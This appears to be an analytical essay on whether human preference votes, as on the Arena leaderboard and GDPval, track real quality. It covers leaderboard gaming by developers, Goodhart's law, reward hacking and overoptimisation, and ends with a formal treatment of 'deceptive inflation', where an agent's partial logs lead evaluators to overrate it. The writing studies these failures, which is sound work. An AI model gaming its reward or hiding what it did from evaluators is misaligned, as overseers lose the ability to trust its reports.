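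Scores have risen quickly since then. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in 2026, it reported that the model won or tied in 84.9% of comparisons, against 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor to the test, with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this newer test.

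Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its own version of GDPval. On a scale like Arena's, that means Sol's work would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. But Astra beat Sol by 69% to 60% on the company's test of business workflows. On questions about professional documents, Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts, against 27% for Sol. Astra took about half as many steps per GDPval task as Sol, so its work may have been less thorough. The tests also use different tasks. Still, someone choosing between the two models would pick Sol based on the comparisons and Astra based on the scores against set criteria.

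Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their test has no upper limit because they can replace the human professional in the comparisons with ever stronger models. Like Huyen's version of this argument, theirs holds only while graders can tell which piece of work is better. When a model scores 84.9%, the human's work wins outright in only about 15% of comparisons, and graders with the same training as that human will increasingly have to choose between two pieces of work that are both better than their own.

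High scores on GDPval also don't carry over to all professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers fields such as chip design, biology and law, and the best model scores 12% on it. The two benchmarks' percentages measure different things, but a buyer who had seen only the GDPval score might expect too much.

GDPval also measures only which outputs graders prefer. It can show that a grader prefers one of two contracts, but it doesn't test whether that contract is less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

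### Adoption

It is harder to establish whether people go on to use the models they prefer. None of the studies described so far followed people for long enough to find out. Cheng and colleagues came closest with their flattering and critical advisers, but they only asked participants how willing they would be to return.

Even a strong correlation between Arena rank and market share would prove little, because a high rank might cause the usage it appears to predict. Companies consult leaderboards when they choose a model, and Arena suggests using AutoEval to draw up a shortlist.

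Preferences can also fail to predict usage because Arena's voters, unlike customers, don't pay for the answers they compare. According to IBTimes UK, many OpenAI employees turn first to GPT-6.2 Sol, the company's cheaper model for everyday work, although OpenAI built Astra for more demanding projects. On one coding benchmark, Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task. Someone could prefer Astra's answers in every blind comparison and still reasonably choose Sol for most work because it costs less.

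A sound test would give people two models at the same price, record which one they preferred in a blind comparison, and then count how often they opened each over the following months. If preferences did predict usage, they would be useful for forecasting sales, but that would not show that the popular model was right more often.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Testing whether preferences predict real results requires producing those results, which is usually expensive. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this for research ideas about new ways of prompting language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a human researcher or an AI system had written them, and they rated the AI system's ideas higher. The new study tested whether the AI system's ideas also led to better research.

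The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea on a topic they preferred. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 experts, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table shows the average ratings before and after the projects were carried out.

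| Rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell far more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The AI ideas ended up scoring lower than the human ones, but with only 43 projects, that reversal could be due to chance. A funder who had relied on the first set of ratings would have favoured the AI ideas without getting better projects.

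Reviewers often assumed the ideas would work when they rated them. One wrote that an idea's success was "pretty hard to predict" but that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After the experiments were run, almost all reviewers discussed how well the method had performed. They also noticed problems they had missed in the written ideas, such as weak comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs.

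Some of the AI ideas' initial appeal came from plans that were expensive to carry out. In one AI proposal, native speakers of different languages were to judge the results, and a reviewer singled this out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human evaluation. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost their human evaluations this way, but excluding those six barely changed the study's results.

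Si and colleagues also checked whether the ideas with higher initial ratings did better within each group. For expected effectiveness, the correlation with the later rating was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 among AI ideas, so those first rated more exciting tended to get lower ratings later. With so few projects, these figures are very uncertain. The true correlation for the effectiveness of AI ideas could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. The study therefore gives no sign that experts could predict which ideas would do better, but it can't rule out a moderate ability to do so.

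The later ratings are also opinions, so they are an imperfect measure of results. Reviewers may be stricter about a finished paper than about a proposal, which would explain why the overall rating of human ideas fell by 0.63, but not why the rating of AI ideas fell by three times as much. Effectiveness is the most objective of the four ratings, because reviewers were asked to compare the method's measured performance with that of existing methods.

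### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare methods instead of rating them, and checked their answers against measured results instead of opinions. The experts read descriptions of two methods for the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and chose from the descriptions alone which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The results came from published papers that had tested both methods on at least three benchmarks.

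The researchers recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs of methods in total. About two-thirds of the experts had published on their assigned topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority of a topic's five experts chose the better method in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about what coin flips would achieve. Even the highest-scoring expert on each topic was right only 60% of the time.

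Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which is only a little more than chance would produce. Each expert's own choice helps decide what the majority is, so even if five people flipped coins, each would match the majority 69% of the time.

A version of GPT-4.1 did better after being fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs with known results and given the ability to look up earlier papers. It was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. The scoring was strict, since a choice counted as wrong if it changed when the researchers swapped the order of the methods. But the same rule applied to the fine-tuned version, so the improvement came from the training.

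It is less clear how far this counts against the experts. Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs challenging, and the AI system also did worse on them than on the full set. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy on questions like these could be anywhere from 35% to 63%, and the system's from 50% to 77%. The pairs also came from published papers, so they leave out the hopeless ideas an expert would dismiss at once. We can conclude that experts find it very hard to choose between two plausible methods, but not that their research judgment is worthless.

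Mathematical complexity seems to have misled the experts, who often chose the more complex method in pairs where it had performed worse. The AI system was less susceptible to this, but other visible features still affected its accuracy. Wen and colleagues tested 289 features that might bias it, such as a focus on one specialised task. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the better method had the feature in question and 68.5% when it did not.

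They also tested the system on unpublished ideas from the study by Si and colleagues, comparing each with an existing method. It was right in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. This is promising, but the true accuracy could be as low as 47%. The result should also be compared with a simple rule, such as always picking the existing method, which would do well if most new ideas failed.

The later paper *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also trains models on known results, which it takes from public leaderboards. It reports that small fine-tuned models match or beat much larger ones at predicting which idea will succeed. It covers only language research and acknowledges that it has not yet shown that the predictions help anyone find better ideas.

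### Student ratings and the next course

In these studies, the results arrived within months. Teaching provides a case where an early result and a later one pointed in opposite directions.

In 2010, the economists Scott Carrell and James West published a study of more than 10,000 students at the United States Air Force Academy. At most universities, students choose their professors, so a popular professor may attract better students. The academy assigned students to professors at random, gave everyone in a course the same exams, and required them to take the follow-on courses. Carrell and West could therefore measure how much a calculus professor's teaching affected her students' marks in her own course and in the follow-on courses.

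Professors whose students did well in the first course received better ratings from them, but those students tended to do worse in the follow-on courses. Students of less experienced professors generally did better in the first course, while students of more experienced and better qualified professors did better later. Carrell and West could not observe the teaching itself. One explanation they considered is that some professors taught mainly what the exam required, while others gave students a deeper understanding that helped only in later courses.

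The ratings did predict short-term results, since students rated professors higher when they helped them pass an upcoming exam. If the academy had checked the ratings only against those exams, it would have concluded that the ratings were a good guide to teaching quality and might have promoted the wrong professors. A company can make the same mistake if it checks its users' preferences only against an early result, such as whether they say an answer solved their problem.

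(Student ratings are absolute ratings, not comparisons. But a student who compared two professors at the end of the first course would have had the same difficulty, because she had not yet taken the second.)

### Feedback and visible cues

The feedback used to train GPT-4.1 and Arena's reward model determined which outcome each learned to predict. GPT-4.1 could not predict research results until it had learned from 6,000 of them. Arena's reward model learned to predict votes from millions of votes.

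In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuitions, jointly concluded that an intuition deserves trust if the situation contains regular cues to the outcome and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. A professional Go player meets both conditions on ordinary moves, because she has seen how thousands of games turned out. A researcher carries out only a few ideas a year and seldom learns what would have happened to the ones she rejected. A visitor to Arena who votes on a legal question will probably never find out whether the answer was right.

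Feedback on past outcomes helps people judge new work only if the cues they learned from it still predict quality. Suppose a lawyer has learned over twenty years that untidy contracts often end in court, because people who are careless about numbering tend to be careless about liability too. When she chooses between two contracts drafted by people, she picks the tidier one and is usually right. If an AI model drafts both, and its contracts are tidy whether or not they contain a serious mistake, her experience no longer helps her choose. She may still pick a slightly tidier draft with confidence, because tidiness was a reliable sign in contracts drafted by people.

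Before relying on preferences, a company should test whether preferences about recent work from the same kind of model predict the outcome it cares about. Wen and colleagues did part of this by testing their system on ideas published after its training data ended. Results for research ideas are available within months, but results for pension advice take thirty years. By then, the company could learn only how well customers had judged advice from models it retired decades earlier.

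## How preference rankings influence funding, development and use

Someone choosing a model for pension advice has to rely on the information available now, which for most buyers means benchmark scores and preference rankings.

Benchmarks often fail to separate the leading models. Huyen describes how models mastered GLUE, a 2018 language test, within a year, and researchers had to replace it. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026. In his RLHF course lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says the gaps between their headline scores were too small to help anyone choose, and that people learned the difference by working with them. Expert reviews are scarce. Ion Stoica, one of Arena's founders, says almost all the experts his team asked to evaluate models had no time, according to ZDNet Korea.

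A buyer with no time to try two models can look up which one ranks higher, but a ranking makes small gaps look large. Fable 5's two-point lead over Opus 4.6 in early September could easily have been due to chance, yet it was enough for first place, which a company can advertise.

### What Arena sells

In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly three times its value in May 2025. The venture capital firm Felicis and the investment office of the University of California led the round.

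Arena's site is free to use, and its income comes from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025 to test models for AI developers and other companies. LMArena names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that customers get the results and samples of the votes behind them. Annualised revenue passed $30 million in December. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, told the site's users in *$100M in eight months* that it had passed $100 million by the end of June. Customers pay for what they use, so the income could fall quickly if they tested less. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that Angelopoulos acknowledges the revenue isn't recurring.

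The site Design Arena is in the same business as Arena. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in *Design Arena* that the site was earning $60 million a year by July 2026, mostly from AI developers who pay for private evaluations and launch-day tests.

Arena's customers include companies whose models it ranks. TechCrunch (2026) asked Arena's founders on a podcast whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. Payment need not corrupt the ranking, since the voting is blind, but it lets a company find out what visitors like before deciding what to release. Angelopoulos, one of the founders, tells voters that they are "guiding AI towards your values". The claim has some commercial basis, because developers pay to learn what voters chose.

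### Announcements, bets and routing

Companies advertise high ranks. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, he announced that it ranked first in every category on the leaderboard, ZDNet Korea reports. A rank matters even more when there is little other information about a model. In spring 2025, OpenAI described an update to GPT-4o in a single tweet. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the update sounded significant and pointed out that the new version had just reached second place on Arena.

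People also bet on the ranking on Polymarket, a prediction site where traders buy and sell shares that pay out if a given event happens. The market *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* will pay out on the company that is first in Arena's text table at noon, New York time, on 31 December. If two models tie for first place, the higher unrounded score wins, and if those scores are also equal, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins.

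That market has had only about $10,000 in trades, but others have been larger. Polymarket's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of November* drew $514,000 in trades from 1,302 traders in 2025. Trading on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026 reached $1.88 million, according to Polymarket.

The November market used Arena's scores without "style control", the site's adjustment for length and formatting. A month earlier, Polymarket's *Will Microsoft have the top AI model on October 31* had used the scores with style control. A similar adjustment changes the order of models in the ranking on Compar:IA, a French site, so the setting could affect which company is judged to have the "best" model.

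Such bets reward inside knowledge. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that in December 2025, four Polymarket accounts together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th, which raised suspicions of insider trading. An employee who had seen the results of a private Arena test would have the same kind of advantage in a market on the ranking.

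Arena also uses its votes to route users' requests. Its router, Max, chooses a model for each request. Sacra's *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure* reports that Arena trained Max on more than five million votes. Earlier voters' preferences therefore affect which model answers a user, even if that user has never compared two answers.

### When a high rank brings in customers

These uses make it hard to test the ranking against the market. Suppose 1,000 companies are choosing between two equally good models, and chance has put one two points ahead in the ranking. If 600 companies choose the leader without further evaluation and the other 400 split evenly, the leader gets 800 customers and its rival gets 200. The gap comes entirely from companies that followed the ranking, but an analyst who later compared ranks with market shares would conclude that the ranking had predicted adoption very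 well.

A high rank also brings a model more votes. Asplund writes in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that people visit Arena partly to try models that aren't yet public. Arena shows the best models more often, so their developers collect more prompts and votes, which can help them make their next model more popular. If Max then sends more requests to the models that voters liked, usage of those models rises without Max's users choosing between models.

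Analysts could use near-ties to measure how much the rank itself affects usage. When two models are a point or two apart, which one ranks first is largely chance. An analyst could take many such pairs and compare how much usage each model gained after the ranking appeared. If the first-placed models consistently gained more, quality would be an unlikely reason, because the two groups would be about equally good on average. Differences in price and brand would add noise, so the analyst would need far more pairs than the top of one leaderboard supplies in a month.

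### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's announcement mentioned "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on Arena, which placed it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first reported this as Maverick's rank, then corrected himself because Meta had released a different version.

Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. That version's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena also changed its policies and added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard,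 where it came 32nd, The Decoder reports, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*.

Meta had a partial defence. Arena's rules did not forbid customised models, and the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". He also said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was on bad terms with Meta's AI division, but he had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed his employer of more than a decade.

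Many models had similar scores, so the fall from 2nd to 32nd looks larger than it was. The released Maverick was respectable on benchmarks with known answers, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models in its index at the time. The battles also can't show how much of the drop came from emoticons and length, because the two versions may have differed in other ways.

People noticed the substitution because they could download Maverick and compare its answers with those on Arena. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, it is much harder for outsiders to check that customers get the version voters saw.

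### Many versions, one published score

Meta had tried many versions on Arena before the release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles.

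Arena let developers test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. To find unreleased models, researchers collected Arena battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Twenty-seven appeared to be Meta's and ten Google's, while none came from an academic laboratory. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their origin.

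Even if the versions are equally good, this raises the published score. Each measured score contains some random error, and a company that publishes the highest one tends to pick a version that was lucky. If the errors have a standard deviation of $s$ and a company tests $N$ versions, its expected bonus is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] - \text{true score} = c_N\, s$$

where $c_N$ is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for twenty-seven. With an $s$ of 10 points, 27 versions would add about 20 points.

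Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same Cohere model to Arena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was noise because the uncertainty ranges overlap. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose to publish the higher score still gains 17 points.

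The two sides also disagree about the size of the bonus. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. These can't both be right, since more versions should give a larger bonus. Arena objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It calculates that a company testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, and that the bonus fades as new votes arrive. Arena's figure is plausible, since the formula above gives about 14 points for the same case. Arena calls the effect minimal, but 11 points would have covered most of the gap between tenth place and first in September 2026.

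Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Google tested ten, so the rule would not have applied. If Arena keeps the earlier votes in the average, an 11-point bonus from 3,000 votes would shrink only to about 7 points after 2,000 new ones. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score.

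New votes remove the effect of luck on a model's score, but versions of a model can also differ in ways that voters notice. Singh and colleagues submitted two candidate versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. A gap that size would seldom arise by chance, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

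Arena sees private testing as useful because it helps developers find their best model, which here means the version that voters prefer. Users benefit if that version wins because it is more accurate, but it may also win because it uses more bold text. In that case it will keep its lead, because new voters will like the bold text too.

Arena also rejected the charge that its testing policy was secret or favoured large companies. It said that it had published the policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit versions if there was capacity, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025. Arena added that it had only ever published results for publicly available models. That is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick, which was on the leaderboard although Meta hadn't released it.

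### Who gets the prompts and votes

Private tests also give a company data. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt the model answers, but one whose model runs on somebody else's servers can request only 20% of the data from its battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the small company Reka.

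Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. This disagreement is mostly about definitions, because Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for *fully* open-source models and count open-weight models separately. Together the two groups come to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat one another. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, where an AI judge compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate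 rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively.

Arena points out that no human voted in this experiment, so the result doesn't prove that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. But rankings on ArenaHard closely follow Arena's, which makes some gain likely. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model adapted to Arena without improving in general. The MMLU scores fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the model had become better at answering people's questions without learning new facts.

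"The Leaderboard Illusion" makes a weaker complaint about retired models. It reports that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly. Open models were retired only slightly more often than proprietary ones, at 88 to 89% against 80%. Retirement can still distort scores when visitors change what they ask. The share of prompts in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model that was good at Russian but left the site early would not have benefited from that growth.

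### Is comparison hard to game?

Huyen calls comparative evaluation "relatively hard to game" because there is no easy way to cheat, such as by training a model on the reference answers. She thinks this is why many people trust public comparative leaderboards more than any others. According to TechCrunch, Arena's founders also say that Arena can't be gamed the way a fixed benchmark can.

Huyen is right that Arena has no reference answers to leak, but a developer can still raise a model's score. It can submit many versions and publish the highest score, which is partly luck, train on the questions that visitors ask, or adjust the model to their tastes. Votes can also be faked. Singh and colleagues cite studies in which people worked out which model had written an answer and voted accordingly. Arena limits votes per internet address and checks for bots.

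More votes will eventually correct a lucky score, but not the score of a model that its developer has adjusted to voters' tastes, because that score accurately reflects what voters prefer. People preferred the experimental Maverick's answers often enough to put it second, but Meta's use of that score to promote a different model misled the public. If Meta had released the experimental version instead, its second place would have been a fair record of the votes, and buyers would have received a model customised to win votes.

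## Why optimising for preference weakens its link with quality

If voters favour a model for its bold text, a ranking based on their votes may mislead a buyer, but the model's answers stay the same. A company *optimises* for preference when it uses votes to pick which answer to show, which version to release or how to train the next model. The votes then change what people read. Someone who prefers the better of two ordinary answers 75% of the time provides a useful measurement, but her favourite out of a hundred answers, or an answer that a model has learned to write for her, may not be as good as she thinks.

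### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, traces *Goodhart's law* to this remark. People usually shorten the law to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither wording specifies how bad the result will be. Suppose a company wants quality but optimises a score, the *proxy*, instead. In a weak version of the law, quality keeps rising with the proxy, but by less than the proxy suggests. In a strong version, raising the proxy lowers quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a formal definition of *reward hacking* that matches the strong version, in which optimising an imperfect proxy strictly lowers expected performance on the true objective.

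### Keeping the best of 100 answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a request, and the company keeps the one to which an evaluator gives the highest score:

$$\text{score} = wQ + S$$

$Q$ is hidden quality and $S$ is surface appeal. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weight $w$ is how much quality influences the evaluator relative to appeal. It equals $a/b$ in the earlier vote model.

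The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner leads by that much in *score*. To get its expected lead in quality, multiply by the correlation between score and quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{winner}}] = 2.51 \times \frac{w + \rho}{\sqrt{w^2 + 2\rho w + 1}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and appeal among the model's answers. The table gives four cases, with gains in standard deviations.

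| Weight on quality ($w$) | Correlation of quality and appeal ($\rho$) | How often she prefers the better of two answers | Change in quality, best of 100 | Change in appeal, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | +1.77 | +1.77 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 56% | +0.49 | +2.46 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | +2.51 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 39% | −0.82 | +2.46 |

Selection works well for an evaluator with a weight of 1, because the winner's expected quality is 1.77 standard deviations above average, better than about 96% of what the model writes. If she can barely check the answers and her weight is 0.2, the winner's expected quality is better than that of only about 69% of answers, while its appeal beats more than 99%. Past her verification limit, then, the process selects mainly for how good an answer looks. The company can't see this in the scores, because the winner's score is 2.51 standard deviations above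 average in both cases.

Writing more answers doesn't improve quality much. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the evaluator with a weight of 0.2 gains 0.76 in quality and 3.78 in appeal.

The score is also a worse measure of quality among the winners. At a weight of 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all answers. If the company repeats the selection for many requests, the correlation among the winners is about 0.39. The winners all have high scores, so the remaining differences in score are less useful for telling which of them is good.

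In the last row, quality and appeal are negatively correlated. This could happen if the most accurate answers to a hard question are full of caveats while the wrong ones are confident. Crowdworkers in an earlier experiment did mark cautious answers down heavily. The winner is worse than about 79% of the model's answers, and with 10,000 candidates the loss in quality grows from 0.82 to 1.26. Under the formula, selection lowers quality whenever $w$ is smaller than $-\rho$. An evaluator with a weight of 1 would still gain 1.25.

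Quality and appeal may also be positively correlated. If the correlation is +0.5, an evaluator who gives quality a weight of 0.2 gains 1.58 in quality, and one who can't perceive quality at all still gains 1.25. So optimising for preference can work past the verification limit, but only while good answers tend to look good. The company would need some way of checking quality to find out whether they do.

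### When a good measure picks the worst answer

When score and quality are normally distributed, a positive correlation between them guarantees that selecting answers by score helps, but with other distributions it may not. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a third, which exploits a flaw in the scoring, 2% of the time.

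| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploits the scoring | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Score and quality are strongly correlated, at about 0.88, but the worst answer has the highest score. If the company takes one answer at random, average quality is 0.74. If it keeps the highest-scoring of four, average quality rises to 0.84, because it usually gets the good answer. With 100 answers to choose from, the worst answer, though rare, turns up 87% of the time, and average quality drops to 0.47. From 19 answers onwards, the company would do better to pick one at random.

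A test on ordinary answers would probably have missed the problem, because the rare answer hardly ever appears among them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the general case, in which a measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, only a very weak Goodhart's law applies. If very large discrepancies are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases.

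### Measuring overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as a model optimises a learned score. To avoid the cost of human judgments, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

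The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. The researchers called this *overoptimisation* and found that two formulas described it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves, with different values for each method. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the penalty in RLHF.)

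For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because $n$ grows roughly exponentially with $d^2$, the fall can take far more answers than the rise. If the peak came at 100 answers, the score would, by the formula, return to its starting level at about 5 million. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

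Larger proxies and more data both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher score and gained less, but overoptimised by about the same amount.

Gao and colleagues attribute the early shortfall partly to *regressional* Goodhart, in which choosing high-scoring answers partly selects for random error, as it selected for appeal in the best-of-100 example. This alone can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

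Gao and colleagues mention two further mechanisms. In *causal* Goodhart, for example, length and quality are correlated because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the model actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas may not hold for more capable ones.

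The experiment also leaves out the problem that matters most past the verification limit, which is that human evaluators may choose answers that merely appear to be what they want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this omission. Their gold model takes the place of human votes, so the curves show only how far the proxy departs from the votes. In the best-of-100 example, the proxy predicted the evaluator's score perfectly, and quality still hardly rose. Overoptimisation of the reward model would be an additional problem.

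Later work has filled in some gaps. Researchers found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the amount of preference data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

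$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

So a developer with few comparisons gains nothing by letting the model move further from its starting point, and may do harm. More comparisons help, but slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, going from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller proxies, and prompts from Arena. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. A simpler rule based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data don't clearly favour the square root in that case, though they rule out gains proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The researchers compare reward optimisation to choosing the largest of many normal draws, which is the calculation in the best-of-100 example. Their gold model provides both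 the labels and the final scores, so the rule doesn't cover mistakes that evaluators share.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

So far the evaluator has seen the whole answer. When a model works as an agent, running commands or searching the web, much of what it does may be hidden from her. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who see only a partial record, such as a log file.

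They assume that the evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the record with the higher expected value. Ordinary RLHF then learns the value she expects, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true value, $G$. For any sequence of events $s$, she can err in two directions:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

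$E^+$ is her overestimate and $E^-$ her underestimate. A *policy* $\pi$ is a way of behaving, and a bar marks the average over everything that the policy does. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value that it appears to have. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator overestimates the policy more, and it looks better than the reference.
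- *Overjustification*: $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but its true value is lower.

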